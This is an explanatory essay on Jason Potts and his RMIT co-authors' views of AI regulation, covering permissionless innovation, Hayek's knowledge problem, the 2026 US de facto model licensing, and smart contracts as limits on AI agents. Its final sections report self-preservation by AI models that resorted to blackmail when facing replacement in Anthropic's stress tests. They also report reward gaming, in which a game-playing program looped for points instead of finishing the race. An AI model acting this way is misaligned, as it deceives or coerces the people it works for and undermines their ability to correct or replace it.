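# Jason Potts on AI regulation: permissionless innovation and precautionary control

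## Who is Jason Potts, and what is on record about his view of AI regulation?

Jason Potts is an economist who studies how new technologies arise and which rules help or hinder them. Much of his later work is about blockchains, ledgers that many computers keep jointly without a central authority, and he has also written about artificial intelligence since at least 2023. Governments can let people build and use AI and deal with harms as they appear, or hold it back until somebody has shown that it is safe. Economists of innovation have long argued about the same choice for other technologies. Two of Potts's regular co-authors, Chris Berg and Darcy Allen of RMIT University in Melbourne, lean firmly towards the first approach. Potts's own opinion is much less well documented, and inferring it from his co-authors' statements risks crediting him with things he never wrote.

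Potts earned his first degree at the University of Otago and his doctorate at Lincoln University, both in New Zealand, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Jason Potts*. In 2000 he won the Joseph A. Schumpeter Prize for applying network theory to evolutionary economics, which treats growth as a process of variation and selection among ideas and firms. *Professor Jason Potts*, a biography from George Washington University's GW Competition & Innovation Lab, describes his field as the creation and use of new knowledge in its "institutional context".

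In this literature, institutions are the formal or informal rules people use to coordinate, including markets, contracts, firms and laws. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a paper on economies of AI agents, follows the economists Douglass North and Elinor Ostrom in defining them as shared rule systems that constrain behaviour, lower the cost of dealing with others and make cooperation worth each person's while. A blockchain can count as an institution because it can record who owns what and carry out agreements. Potts was a chief investigator at the Australian Research Council's Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S). According to ADM+S's *Jason Potts*, he and his team pioneered the study of blockchains as institutions, under the name "institutional cryptoeconomics".

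Potts is now Professor of Economics at Alfaisal University in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. His staff profile there, *Prof. jpotts David Potts*, lists him as the founder and former director of RMIT's Blockchain Innovation Hub. He also co-edits the *Journal of Institutional Economics* and is a research affiliate at MIT's Sloan School. Older biographies still place him in Melbourne. One, on The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, also lists him as an adjunct fellow at the Institute of Public Affairs, a free-market think tank.

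Most of the collaboration began at the hub. Berg co-founded it, and in October 2023 Medianet (2023) introduced Berg to journalists as an expert on blockchain, regulation and civil liberties. Allen was then the hub's deputy director and is now an associate professor of economics at RMIT, the title the Digital Economy Council of Australia used when it welcomed him to its podcast, *The House is Digital*. The third regular co-author, Davidson (2024), gave the hub as an affiliation in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*. Aaron Lane, another hub researcher, made a submission to a state parliament with Allen and Berg, *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence in New South Wales* (Allen, Berg and Lane, 2023). Nataliya Ilyushina, also a hub researcher, has written with Potts and commented on AI rules for the university's news service in RMIT's *AI industry leaders call for more regulation*.

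### Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle

Permissionless innovation is the policy default that people may build and use a new technology without prior approval, while the law deals with harms as they appear. The precautionary principle is the opposite default, under which possible serious harm justifies restricting a technology before the harm is proved. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who wrote the book *Permissionless Innovation*, applied the contrast to AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, a 2022 essay published by the Technology Liberation Front. He writes that innovation is "guilty until proven innocent" under the precautionary principle and the reverse under permissionless innovation.

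These are defaults, and each allows exceptions. Thierer would leave most AI to remedies that apply after the event, such as lawsuits over injuries or broken contracts, product recalls and consumer protection law. But Thierer accepts the most extreme precautionary controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". Thierer puts autonomous weapons in that class and thinks some police uses of algorithmic profiling may already belong there. Read literally, the "or" in that list would admit a harm that is catastrophic but neither probable nor immediate. The rest of the essay supports a narrower reading, since Thierer also insists that critics prove their case with a proper cost-benefit analysis.

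In a white paper summarised in the Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Gilad Rosner of the IoT Privacy Forum and Vian Bakir of Bangor University argue that some policymakers in the United States and Britain present precaution as a kind of Luddism to serve a libertarian agenda, and so offer the public a false choice between innovation and regulation. Their counter-example is the European Union's draft AI regulation, which would have banned a few uses outright, including subliminal manipulation that could cause harm and some forms of social scoring. The draft encouraged voluntary codes of conduct for systems outside the high-risk class and required transparency for certain systems, such as emotion detectors. Rosner and Bakir point out that supporters of permissionless innovation also recommend codes of conduct and transparency.

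The charge of caricature has some force against Thierer's wording. In the essay, the precautionary principle may keep a technology off the market until its creators prove that it "will not cause any theoretical harms". Nobody could prove that about anything. The sentence Thierer then quotes as the classic formulation, from the Wingspread Statement of 1998, asks for much less: precautionary measures where an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. A duty to monitor would satisfy it. (The statement goes on to place the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, which brings it closer to Thierer's version, though still some way short of disproving every theoretical harm.)

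This criticism applies more strongly to Potts's colleagues. Allen and colleagues describe the precautionary principle as "overweighting the current tangible harms" of a technology and underweighting its future benefits. That description makes precaution a mistake by definition, which leaves nothing to argue about. It also gets the timing wrong, because precaution is mainly about harms that nobody has yet demonstrated. Current, tangible harms are the ones that permissionless innovation leaves to courts and regulators.

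Rosner and Bakir are not wholly fair either. They say permissionless innovation treats government regulation as the enemy of innovation, but Thierer gives courts and agencies a standing role and says the approach is not anarchy. Without both caricatures, the disagreement is narrower and concerns who must show what before a particular use of AI goes ahead. A person can answer that question differently for a chatbot and a weapon, which is one reason Potts's general sympathies, whatever they are, cannot substitute for a stated position.

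### What Potts signed, and what his colleagues signed without him

No op-ed, parliamentary submission, interview or blog post on AI regulation by Potts alone has come to light. Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1* lists 245 submissions to the Senate's 2024 inquiry into AI. Number 21 is from Allen, Berg and Lane. Neither Potts nor Davidson is a named author of any submission on the list.

Potts wrote one paper on a related subject by himself, "The Use of Knowledge in a Digital Economy". He co-wrote "Large Language Models Reduce Agency Costs" and "Institutions to Constrain Chaotic Robots" with colleagues. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and agency costs are the losses and monitoring expenses that arise when someone acts for you but has their own aims. All three papers came out on SSRN, an online library of working papers. His colleagues wrote the other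 items in the table without him.

| Who signed | Item | Date and venue | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potts alone | "The Use of Knowledge in a Digital Economy" | 2023, SSRN | Knowledge in the digital economy |
| Potts, Allen, Berg and Ilyushina | "Large Language Models Reduce Agency Costs" | 2023, SSRN | Language models and the cost of delegating work |
| Berg, Davidson and Potts | "Institutions to Constrain Chaotic Robots" | 2023, SSRN | Blockchain contracts as a check on language models |
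| Ilyushina | Comment to RMIT | 19 May 2023, university news page | Whether strict AI rules are premature |
| Allen, Berg and Lane | Submission 48, Allen and colleagues | 12 December 2023, New South Wales Legislative Council | Errors, bias, work and competition in generative AI |
| Davidson | Article, Davidson | 11 March 2024, Cambridge University Press | Whether AI makes central planning workable |
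| Allen, Berg and Lane | Submission 21, in the list from the Parliament of Australia | 2024, Senate inquiry | Generative AI, including bias and error |
| Allen | Podcast interview, Digital Economy Council of Australia | Undated | Technology policy and room for experiment |

The title of the solo paper recalls Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to plan an economy is scattered, often unspoken, and beyond the reach of any single authority, which economists now call the knowledge problem. Allen and colleagues cite Potts's paper for the modest point that people who work with generative AI have to judge its outputs and adapt to them, much as an entrepreneur does. The title can reasonably be taken as a sign of Potts's sympathies in economics, but reading a policy on AI into it would be a stretch.

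"Chaotic robots" comes closest to a statement of Potts's view on AI regulation. According to Future Campus' *Blockchain offers opportunity to contain 'chaotic robots'*, Berg, Davidson and Potts think language models are too unpredictable to control anything that needs security. They propose that users write down what a model may and may not do in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out agreed terms automatically. They argue that this gives better security than a regulator could. This is evidence that Potts prefers contracts to regulators, but its scope is limited. The paper is about making models dependable enough for practical jobs, including handling email, and the three say that their solution does not require thinking about safety on a "civilisational timescale". Whether parliament should make developers of powerful models get a licence or pass a test is a separate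 question.

In their submission, Allen, Berg and Lane warn that licensing AI models risks locking in early rules and inviting regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the firms it governs. Three of their 13 footnotes cite Potts's work: one on the savings that generative AI may bring to economic transactions, one on the unpredictability of its outputs, and one on the judgement its users exercise. They cite Thierer on the precautionary principle. The passage on licensing cites no academic source, only a Reuters report that OpenAI's chief executive had proposed licences to the US Congress. The submission therefore draws partly on Potts for its economics, but its policy conclusion is that of Allen, Berg and Lane, who signed it.

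Their Senate submission seems to reuse the text of the New South Wales document. The committee quoted the submission twice in Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 2*, on bias and on "hallucinations" (plausible outputs that may be false), and both passages match that document almost word for word. Potts's name might also be on an earlier submission about generative AI in education, made to a House of Representatives inquiry. Allen and colleagues credit it only to "RMIT Blockchain Innovation Hub Researchers" and say it dealt with the technology's benefits.

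Potts's affiliations do not settle what his view of AI regulation is, because his colleagues have taken different positions. While those at the hub were arguing against early rules, *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (Weatherall, Bednarz and colleagues, 2023) told the federal government that the centre gave "qualified support" to a risk-based approach, under which developers would have to identify and reduce certain dangers before deploying a system. Potts is not among the contributors to that submission or to the centre's submission to the Senate, *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (Weatherall, Angus and colleagues, 2024).

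Ilyushina, however, did contribute to the 2023 submission. Eleven weeks earlier, the economist had told RMIT's news service that stringent regulation was premature, and that government should regulate only proven harms, after a thorough cost-benefit analysis. Perhaps Ilyushina saw no conflict between that position and the submission, or contributed to a part that had nothing to do with regulating in advance. Weatherall and colleagues caution against assuming that every contributor or every member of the centre agrees with all of the submission. Ilyushina's view is therefore hard to establish from it, and the view of a chief investigator who signed nothing is even harder to establish.

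Co-authoring a paper is better evidence of someone's views than belonging to an organisation, since an author normally endorses the paper's argument. It is therefore fair to say that Potts considers language models too erratic to trust unaided with sensitive tasks, and that he would rather have users bind them by contract than have a regulator vouch for them. Given his field, his co-authors and the fellowship at the Institute of Public Affairs, he probably also favours permissionless innovation as a default, but this is a guess. Even if it is right, someone who would allow an email assistant to operate under a smart contract might still want licensing for the most capable models, much as Thierer wants precaution for autonomous weapons.

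## Why do Potts and his co-authors distrust precautionary rules?

Potts has also argued for permissionless innovation outside AI. *Inclusive Innovation Policy*, a chapter of his 2019 book *Innovation Commons*, bases a general approach to policy on this idea and on the work of Calestous Juma, who studied why people resist new technologies. Potts thinks governments mostly support the "friends of innovation" and would do better to oppose its enemies, meaning people who stifle new ideas to protect their existing investments. He also wants policy to help the two sides bargain over compensation for the losers. Winton Bates, who discussed the book on a blog, wrote "Good luck with that!" about its hope for a social contract "tolerant of innovation and prepared to engage with its enemies".

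The book came out three years before ChatGPT. The arguments about AI itself come mostly from Davidson and Allen, and some are much stronger than others.

### What a planner cannot know

Davidson asks whether AI has made central planning workable. In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that nobody could work out how best to use an economy's resources without market prices. Oskar Lange, another economist, held in 1936 that planners who knew people's preferences and the available resources could calculate the right prices themselves. Hayek replied that Lange had taken this knowledge for granted, when people have to discover it by buying, selling and trying things. If Hayek is right, a faster computer does not help planners much, because calculation was never the main difficulty.

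Davidson restates this as a difference between information and knowledge. Information consists of facts that somebody already has, and AI is very good at collecting and sorting them. Knowledge takes judgement, and some of it comes into being only when a person has to act. Davidson borrows the economist Lynne Kiesling's example of deciding how much to pay for a can of sparkling water. Most people could not name a price in the abstract. They find out at an airport, where a can costs $1.99 and the fountain is free, or after a five-mile walk on a hot day. Before they choose, there is no figure for an AI to look up. Davidson grants that an AI can forecast that cold drinks will sell well in hot weather, but a shopkeeper can make the same forecast.

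Large companies do plan, but Davidson argues that they can do so only because outside markets supply them with prices and sales figures. Managers at General Motors had worked hard to pass local information up to head office, yet a downturn in 1924 revealed that the company had no reliable data on sales of its own cars. Its president, Alfred Sloan, set up a system of dealer reports and hired an outside firm to supply figures on new car registrations, which existed because governments required them. The case supports Davidson's point about markets, but it also shows that a central office can get some of the information it lacks by demanding reports, which regulators can do too.

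### Which of Davidson's premises still hold

Davidson classed language models as narrow AI, built for a specific task, and wrote that general AI was mostly confined to science fiction. That view is out of date. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the advocacy group Center for American Progress, describes the leading models as general-purpose systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, which is now the usual description.

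The claim that language models cannot generalise beyond their training data has also held up badly. Davidson took it from a 2023 study of models trained on mathematical functions instead of language. By late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, so those proofs could not have been in the training data. Calling AI "backward looking" is wrong for the same reason, because a system that learns from past records isn't necessarily limited to repeating them.

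It is harder to say whether AI still lacks entrepreneurial insight, which Davidson called impossible for it "at present". Software can check a proof, but only a market can test a hunch about what customers will want. Davidson's description of AI as a "non-market mechanism" is also in tension with Allen's work, which expects people to give AI agents money and let them trade. An agent that bids for things takes part in the process by which, on Hayek's account, people discover prices.

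Most of this leaves the case against central planning intact. Even a brilliant system cannot know preferences that people have not yet formed, although better forecasts would reduce a planner's mistakes, perhaps by a lot. The outdated premises matter more for regulation. If a tool could never go beyond its data, it would seldom surprise its makers, and precaution would seem excessive. But a system that can do new things is harder for a regulator to predict and may cause new kinds of harm.

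### The missing step from planning to regulation

Davidson's paper contains no argument about AI regulation. Its closest passage is a sentence on "libertarian paternalism", the policy of nudging people towards better choices while leaving them free to refuse. Davidson cites earlier work with Berg, in which they argued that paternalists cannot second-guess what consumers want.

A conclusion about regulation requires a few more premises. A regulator who restricts a use of AI must judge that its harms outweigh its benefits. The benefits depend on the circumstances of the people who would have used it, which the regulator does not know. So the regulator will sometimes block things worth having, and will rarely learn of the mistake because the blocked products never appear.

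This is a reasonable argument, but it proves less than the argument against planning. An authority that sets a speed limit needs to know how speed affects stopping distances and injuries, but not where each driver is going or why. Similarly, enforcing a rule against releasing a model that can break into hospital networks requires testing the model, but little knowledge of consumers' preferences.

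Potts's own account of Hayek supports the distinction. In *The New Economics of Entrepreneurship, Innovation and Institutions* (2016), notes for a talk on Australian agriculture, he separates scientific and technical knowledge from local knowledge of time and place. He calls the local kind very difficult to centralise and "only discovered through experiment". Whether a model can write working attack code is largely a technical question, and a laboratory can answer much of it. How much damage the code would do in a particular hospital depends more on local knowledge.

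The knowledge problem is worse for rules that sort future uses into safe and dangerous ones. Legislators set speed limits after people had been driving for some time, but a parliament that lists high-risk uses of AI before most of them exist has to guess. A duty written for chatbots may suit trading agents badly.

But markets have their own knowledge problem here. Prices reflect what buyers and sellers know and want. If a criminal uses a cheap model to defraud a pensioner, the pensioner was no party to the sale, and the model's price does not include the loss unless some law puts it there. Hayek's argument gives no reason to think that developers will learn of such harms on their own. It supports setting some rules in advance, provided they are narrow, easy to revise and tied to dangers someone can measure.

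### Uses found only by experiment

In *On Generative AI Policy*, adapted from remarks for an event in Melbourne, Allen (2024) gives examples of technologies whose eventual uses were unknown at first. Bubble wrap began as wallpaper, the internet as military communications and the slinky as a part for ships' instruments, and people found their later uses by trying things. Allen thinks generative AI is at that stage, and that we can learn little from today's chatbots about what it is for. His example of a bolder use is the trading agents. A person would train a model on preferences such as budget and appetite for risk, then let it invest or vote for them.

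On this view, rules on developing models, such as licences, bans and compulsory audits, do damage before anyone knows what they have prevented. Allen thinks governments should regulate particular applications instead.

This is a persuasive argument against confident prediction, but it doesn't easily justify a presumption in favour of release, because harmful uses are also unpredictable and criminals experiment too. Allen's examples are also all successes that were cheap to test. If textured wallpaper fails to sell, its makers bear most of the loss, whereas an agent with money and authority to trade can lose money for people who never agreed to the trial.

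An experiment also does not have to be a public launch. People can learn a good deal about a system from tests and limited trials. The AI developer Anthropic, for example, announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities, before it released a model of that kind to the public. But Allen is right that people cannot learn from tests and trials the full range of things that millions of users would try.

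Allen's argument about bias raises a similar problem over who bears the harm. He argues that no general model can be unbiased and that governments and committees have biases too, so people should be able to choose among models with different biases. That seems right for someone who wants a chatbot to discuss politics, but it works less well for the recruitment tool Davidson mentions. Amazon trained that tool on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and it learned to favour male candidates for technical jobs. The applicants had not chosen the tool, and competition among vendors would have helped them only if employers had noticed the bias and cared about it.

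### Capture and the American licensing of 2026

Allen's other objection to licensing is that it would concentrate power and reduce competition, leaving a government department to hand out licences to the "few remaining" models. He does not explain how this would happen, but a familiar explanation is that large firms can spread the cost of a licence over more sales than small ones can. They also know more about the technology than the regulator does, so they end up helping to write the tests. In his agriculture notes, Potts makes a related argument that where farm support is allocated politically, lobbying can pay better, or more predictably, than entrepreneurship.

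The United States has since provided a partial test. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" for review of the most advanced models. The order expressly did not authorise any mandatory licence. According to the Center for American Progress, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models ten days later, and the public lost access to both. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. The models became available again on 1 July, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

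On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and by 8 July the administration had cleared a broad release. By the end of June, Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had both concluded that this was licensing in practice. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner lists which models it covers as an open question, and Joe Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports that Protect Democracy is suing for information about it.

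This does not look like regulatory capture, because the leading firms do not seem to have gained from it. Anthropic had to withdraw its best models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed licences to Congress in 2023, but he announced the limited launch as "bad news". According to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, OpenAI also objected to making such government vetting "the long-term default". RANE thought Chinese competitors were the likely winners.

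Some evidence points the other way. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry longed for a return to Biden-style regulation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that Anthropic had argued for letting government block unsafe deployments. A firm that has lost its main product overnight has an obvious reason to want published rules, whatever they do to its rivals, even though believers in regulatory capture will see large firms asking for rules they can afford.

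The episode shows political discretion much more clearly. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Transformer suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, with which it had been feuding over limits on the military use of the company's models. The Center for American Progress points out that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which his family had invested. This example is hypothetical, and the Center, which strongly opposes this president, concedes in the same article that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

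Allen was therefore right that licensing can concentrate power, though in 2026 the power went to the White House, not to incumbent firms. His prediction of fewer models is still untested, because Anthropic's models were unavailable for less than three weeks and we can learn little from a few months of an unpublished scheme about whether small developers would survive a permanent one. The case is also weak evidence against a licensing statute with public criteria and a right of appeal. The Center for American Progress draws nearly the opposite lesson from Allen's. It wants Congress to pass a law giving the president temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

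### Weighing private harm against state power

Davidson and Potts had already worked on a general version of this problem. In *A New Institutional Approach to Innovation Policy* (2016), they object that economists who find a market failure in research tend to assume that government can correct it at almost no cost. They propose choosing the institutions that minimize the social costs of innovation policy. They returned to the subject the same year in *The Social Costs of Innovation Policy*.

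Their approach seems to draw on a framework that Simeon Djankov, Edward Glaeser and three other economists published in 2003. The evidence for this is indirect. In his agriculture notes, Potts cites that paper and a 2015 paper he wrote with Davidson when he discusses the losses that different institutions cause. Lokshin (2015) explains in *Total Factor Productivity and the Institutional Possibility Frontier* that the framework rests on a trade-off between "disorder" and "dictatorship". Disorder means the losses people inflict on one another, for example through fraud or negligence, and dictatorship means the losses the state inflicts through its power, including favouritism and arbitrary bans.

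D is the loss from disorder, and S is the loss the state inflicts. Each way of controlling an activity produces some of both, and the best has the smallest total, D + S. The institutional possibility frontier is the curve of the best available combinations of D and S. Moving along it towards more state control lowers D and raises S, and is worthwhile until lowering D by another dollar would raise S by a dollar.

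Here is an example for an AI product. All the numbers are invented, in millions of dollars a year.

| Arrangement | Disorder (D) | Dictatorship (S) | Total | Total if D is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition and reputation alone | 50 | 5 | 55 | 505 |
| Lawsuits after harm | 25 | 10 | 35 | 260 |
| Licensing by a regulator | 15 | 40 | 55 | 190 |
| State ownership | 12 | 90 | 102 | 210 |

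For the ordinary product, lawsuits give the lowest total loss, 35 million. Licensing prevents another 10 million of private harm but adds 30 million of loss from state power. If the product is dangerous enough to make every private loss ten times larger, licensing becomes the best choice, with a total loss of 190 million against 260 million for lawsuits. The two totals become equal only when licensing's loss from state power reaches 110 million. A secret standard with no appeal might well push the loss that high, and the disclosure and court review that the Center for American Progress wants are ways to reduce it.

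The knowledge problem needs a place in this sum as well. An honest regulator who blocks a useful product out of ignorance has captured nothing and persecuted nobody, but the loss is real and belongs under S. (A harm that nobody can reverse fits awkwardly into any annual total.)

This framework does not favor permissionless innovation by default. In the table, permissionless innovation is the better choice for the ordinary product but not for the dangerous one. Which policy is better in a real case depends on quantities that neither Davidson nor Allen estimates for AI. Davidson and Potts complained that other economists treated the costs of government action as close to zero. Anyone who uses their method to oppose AI licensing has to estimate D as well.

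## What would they rely on instead, and would it restrain unsafe AI?

Allen wants courts and agencies to apply existing law to what people do with AI. In his research on innovation, Potts favours rules that groups make for themselves, and with Berg and Davidson he proposed enforcing such rules in code. These approaches protect the people who choose and use an AI system much better than they protect anyone else.

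### Existing law and a choice of models

Allen separates the development of a model from its application. Rules on development limit what a company may train or require it to submit to an audit. Rules on applications cover the use of a model to defraud or mislead, and governments already have laws against that. If a shop's chatbot invents a refund policy, the shop has misled its customers, just as it would have if an employee had invented the policy.

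One advantage of this approach is that parliament need not rewrite the law of fraud whenever a better model appears. But remedies after the event work only if a victim notices the loss and the law can reach the culprit. Allen described part of this difficulty in his interview with the Digital Economy Council of Australia, saying that if a decentralised organisation has no director, regulators do not know "what door do we knock on to enforce our laws". He was criticising regulators for forcing new kinds of organisation into old categories, but the problem is at least as bad for a policy that relies on old laws.

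Allen and his colleagues rely mostly on users to deal with errors and bias. In their New South Wales submission, they expect people to grow sceptical of AI outputs, check them by other means and decide which biases they can accept for a given job. They also expect competition to give users alternatives among the underlying models, the general interfaces to those models and the applications built on top. Their example is ChatGPT and Bing, which offered different experiences on the same underlying model. This is a weak example for the argument about bias, because two products that share a model probably share many of its biases.

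Buyers also need information to choose between models. Allen objects to compulsory audits partly because he thinks they cannot make a model unbiased. But an audit can still be useful, for example by publishing how often a recruitment model rejects men and equally qualified women. An employer choosing among biased models would need those figures, and a vendor whose figures are bad has little reason to volunteer them.

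### How groups discover rules

Potts's own work explains how useful rules might arise without a legislature. Allen and Potts (2016) argued in *How innovation commons contribute to discovering and developing new technologies* that economists start too late in a technology's development when they begin with firms, markets and governments. Before any of these take up a technology, groups of enthusiasts pool what they know about it and make rules for running the pool, an arrangement Allen and Potts call an innovation commons.

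Potts (2017), in *Governing the innovation commons*, argues that a shared pool is often the efficient arrangement at this stage because information is scattered and the uncertainty is fundamental. One member may know of a possible use and another may know why a similar idea failed, but neither can tell what that knowledge is worth until they put it together. His theory combines Hayek's knowledge problem with Oliver Williamson's work on contracts and Ostrom's on shared resources. It also extends Israel Kirzner's account of how an entrepreneur spots an opportunity, so that it covers groups too.

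Potts's *Innovation Commons* (2019) treats this as a crucial and little-understood phase of cooperation that comes before competitive firms. The publisher's description lists problems that the group's rules must solve, including identity, consent, monitoring and punishment. Members have to know who belongs and be able to penalise people who take without contributing. Bates notes that Potts also cites an example from outside computing, the Republic of Letters, a network of educated Europeans in the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries whose norms supported a marketplace of ideas.

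Potts's account of the commons plausibly explains how people learn what AI agents are good for, since hobbyists and programmers share much of what they find. It is much weaker as an account of restraint, because the rules he describes get members to share knowledge and have no obvious tendency to protect anyone else. A commons can punish a member by expulsion, but someone who has been expelled can keep using a model that anyone can download. Potts also says the commons comes before competitive firms, and a handful of competing companies already make the most capable models.

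Allen wants governments to make room for experiments with rules as well. A regulatory sandbox usually relaxes a few rules for a firm for a limited time, under supervision. Allen wants something closer to a special economic zone, with a different set of laws, and he would like states to compete in this way. He says few firms have used Australia's existing sandbox, and suggests that it is too narrow and that firms entering it reveal what they know without a clear way to leave it.

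Competition between jurisdictions could produce evidence about rules that a single national law cannot. The evidence would be most useful where the harm stays in the place that chose the rule. If a lightly regulated state hosts a model that attacks computers elsewhere, the attack harms people who had no part in choosing that state's rules.

### Binding a chaotic robot in code

Berg, Davidson and Potts apply the same preference for user-made rules to language models in "Institutions to Constrain Chaotic Robots". They begin with the models' unpredictability. According to Future Campus, they attribute the danger of letting models loose to "creativity, hallucinations or lack of alignment with our intentions". Alignment is how far an AI system pursues what its users and developers intend. Allen and colleagues add that this unpredictability also makes the models creative, so developers could not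 remove it without losing something valuable.

Davidson summarises the paper as holding that AI is too unreliable for any decision that requires discretion. Someone could ask a regulator to vouch for the model, but the three economists object that "there is no hierarchical power without discretion". In their view, the user would be replacing an unpredictable machine with an official whose power also needs watching.

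They would use a blockchain to avoid both. Many computers must agree on what a smart contract does, so no single operator can quietly change it. The model can propose an action, but the contract determines whether it goes through. Berg, Davidson and Potts call this a "secure wrapper on an instruction to a compute system". Different groups could use different blockchains with different rules, so the proposal is also a form of institutional discovery. The three expect this use to be the "killer app" for smart contracts, with AI creating value by automating tasks and the blockchain providing the trust.

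Separating proposing from executing is sound, and it does not depend on a blockchain. A bank, for example, can put a limit on a payment card. A blockchain is useful mainly when the parties do not trust any one bank or company to keep the limit in place. It also suits some tasks better than others. *A Paragraph is All It Takes* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to write rules for robot behaviour to Ethereum, a public blockchain. This makes the rules difficult to tamper with, but the robot's own software still has to enforce them.

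### A purchasing agent with a spending limit

Payments suit the scheme best because they can take place on the blockchain itself. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, describes permission as a function P(a, t, s). It takes an agent a, a transaction t and the ledger's current state s, and returns "allow" or "deny". Because the state is an input, the rule can depend on what the agent has already spent or whether its authority has expired.

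Suppose an office gives an agent an account for buying supplies. (The numbers are invented.) The contract allows a payment of x dollars to supplier v only if all of these conditions hold, where S is what the agent has already spent that month:

- x ≤ 1,000
- S + x ≤ 5,000
- v is on a list of approved suppliers

| What the agent does | Contract's output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaces a decimal point and orders $9,000 of paper | Deny | Error stopped |
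| Tries to pay a forged invoice from a stranger | Deny | Fraud stopped |
| Buys $900 of toner that does not fit the printers | Allow | Error missed |
| Pays an approved supplier $950 for goods worth $600 | Allow | Overpayment missed |
| Tries to replace a failed server for $1,400 | Deny | Useful purchase lost |
| Lies to a supplier by email to get a discount | None, as there is no payment to check | Deception missed |

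The office gets one firm guarantee, that the agent cannot spend more than $5,000 a month from this account. Nobody has to understand the model to rely on that, but the code must be correct, and the limit does little good if the agent can also use the company credit card.

The toner is harder to deal with. Code can compare an amount with a limit, but it can't tell from the ledger whether a cartridge fits a printer. If the office made payment depend on a satisfactory delivery, the contract would need an "oracle", a feed that brings outside information onto the blockchain. Oracles go wrong too, and Xia and colleagues report that a misconfigured one cost the Moonwell protocol $1.78 million. An AI tool was credited on a code change to the affected component, though Moonwell's post-mortem did not attribute the failure to AI-written code.

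Davidson, following Williamson, gives the general explanation for the lost server, which is that people cannot foresee every contingency and so write incomplete contracts. An AI might get round this by simulating many possible futures and planning for each, though Davidson thought the systems of 2023 could not do this. Today's much stronger models could probably draft better contracts, but the office would then be relying on one model's judgement to set the limits on another's.

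Drafting mistakes can also be permanent. *Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts* (Do, Sohrabi and Hassan, 2026) points out that nobody can modify a smart contract after deployment, and that developers increasingly use language models to write them. Human programmers have made expensive mistakes too. In joint work, Chris Brown, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, cites the hack that took about $50 million from the DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts, and a flaw in the Parity wallet that froze about $280 million.

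The lie by email matters most for AI safety. The office wrote the contract to protect its own money, and the supplier on the other end of the email had no say in it. A fraudster who used an agent would write a contract that permitted fraud. A spending limit also does little to restrain a model that can write attack code, since an attack need not involve a payment.

Putting agents on a blockchain may even add dangers. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Marino and Juels (2025) argue that such access could open formidable new routes to AI harm. An agent with its own funds could rent servers or pay accomplices without going through a bank that might refuse the transfer. A kill switch would help, but whoever controlled it would have the discretion that Berg, Davidson and Potts wanted to design out.

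### Are machines free of opportunism?

"Large Language Models Reduce Agency Costs" is both the title and the claim of the other 2023 paper, by Allen, Berg, Ilyushina and Potts. Agency costs arise because an employee may, for example, shirk or pad expenses, and a language model has no expenses to pad. Davidson cites the paper when arguing that delegating to an AI should not create an agency problem at all, because "Machines are simply not opportunistic". Opportunism here is Williamson's term for pursuing one's own interest with guile.

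Davidson calls this insight trivial and lists the costs that remain. The user has to put unspoken knowledge into a form the machine can use (T), conditions may turn out differently from what the user expected (M), and the code may contain errors (E). If A is the agency cost of using a person, and other costs are equal, delegation to the machine pays when

T + M + E < A.

The left-hand side has no term for a machine that pursues something its user did not ask for. Economists have since questioned that omission. In a chapter on an economy of AI agents, Hadfield and Koh (2025) warn that machine learning routinely makes an agent's goals opaque and can make the agent behave differently from what economic theory predicts.

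Experiments give more direct evidence. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes stress tests of 16 leading models from several developers. The models worked as email agents at fictional companies, and some resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement or when the company's plans conflicted with their assigned goal. Although the victims were fictional and Anthropic had built scenarios that left the models few other options, the blackmail was still guile by any ordinary standard.

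It is less clear whether the models had interests of their own, since in some of the tests they were defending a goal that the researchers had given them. But a machine can also work against its user's wishes without deceiving anyone. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and rewarded it for points instead of for finishing. The program learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. Economists would recognise the same problem in an employee who works to the bonus formula and neglects the job. One game is not evidence of how often finished AI products behave this way, but it shows that training can produce the conflict of aims that Davidson's premise rules out.

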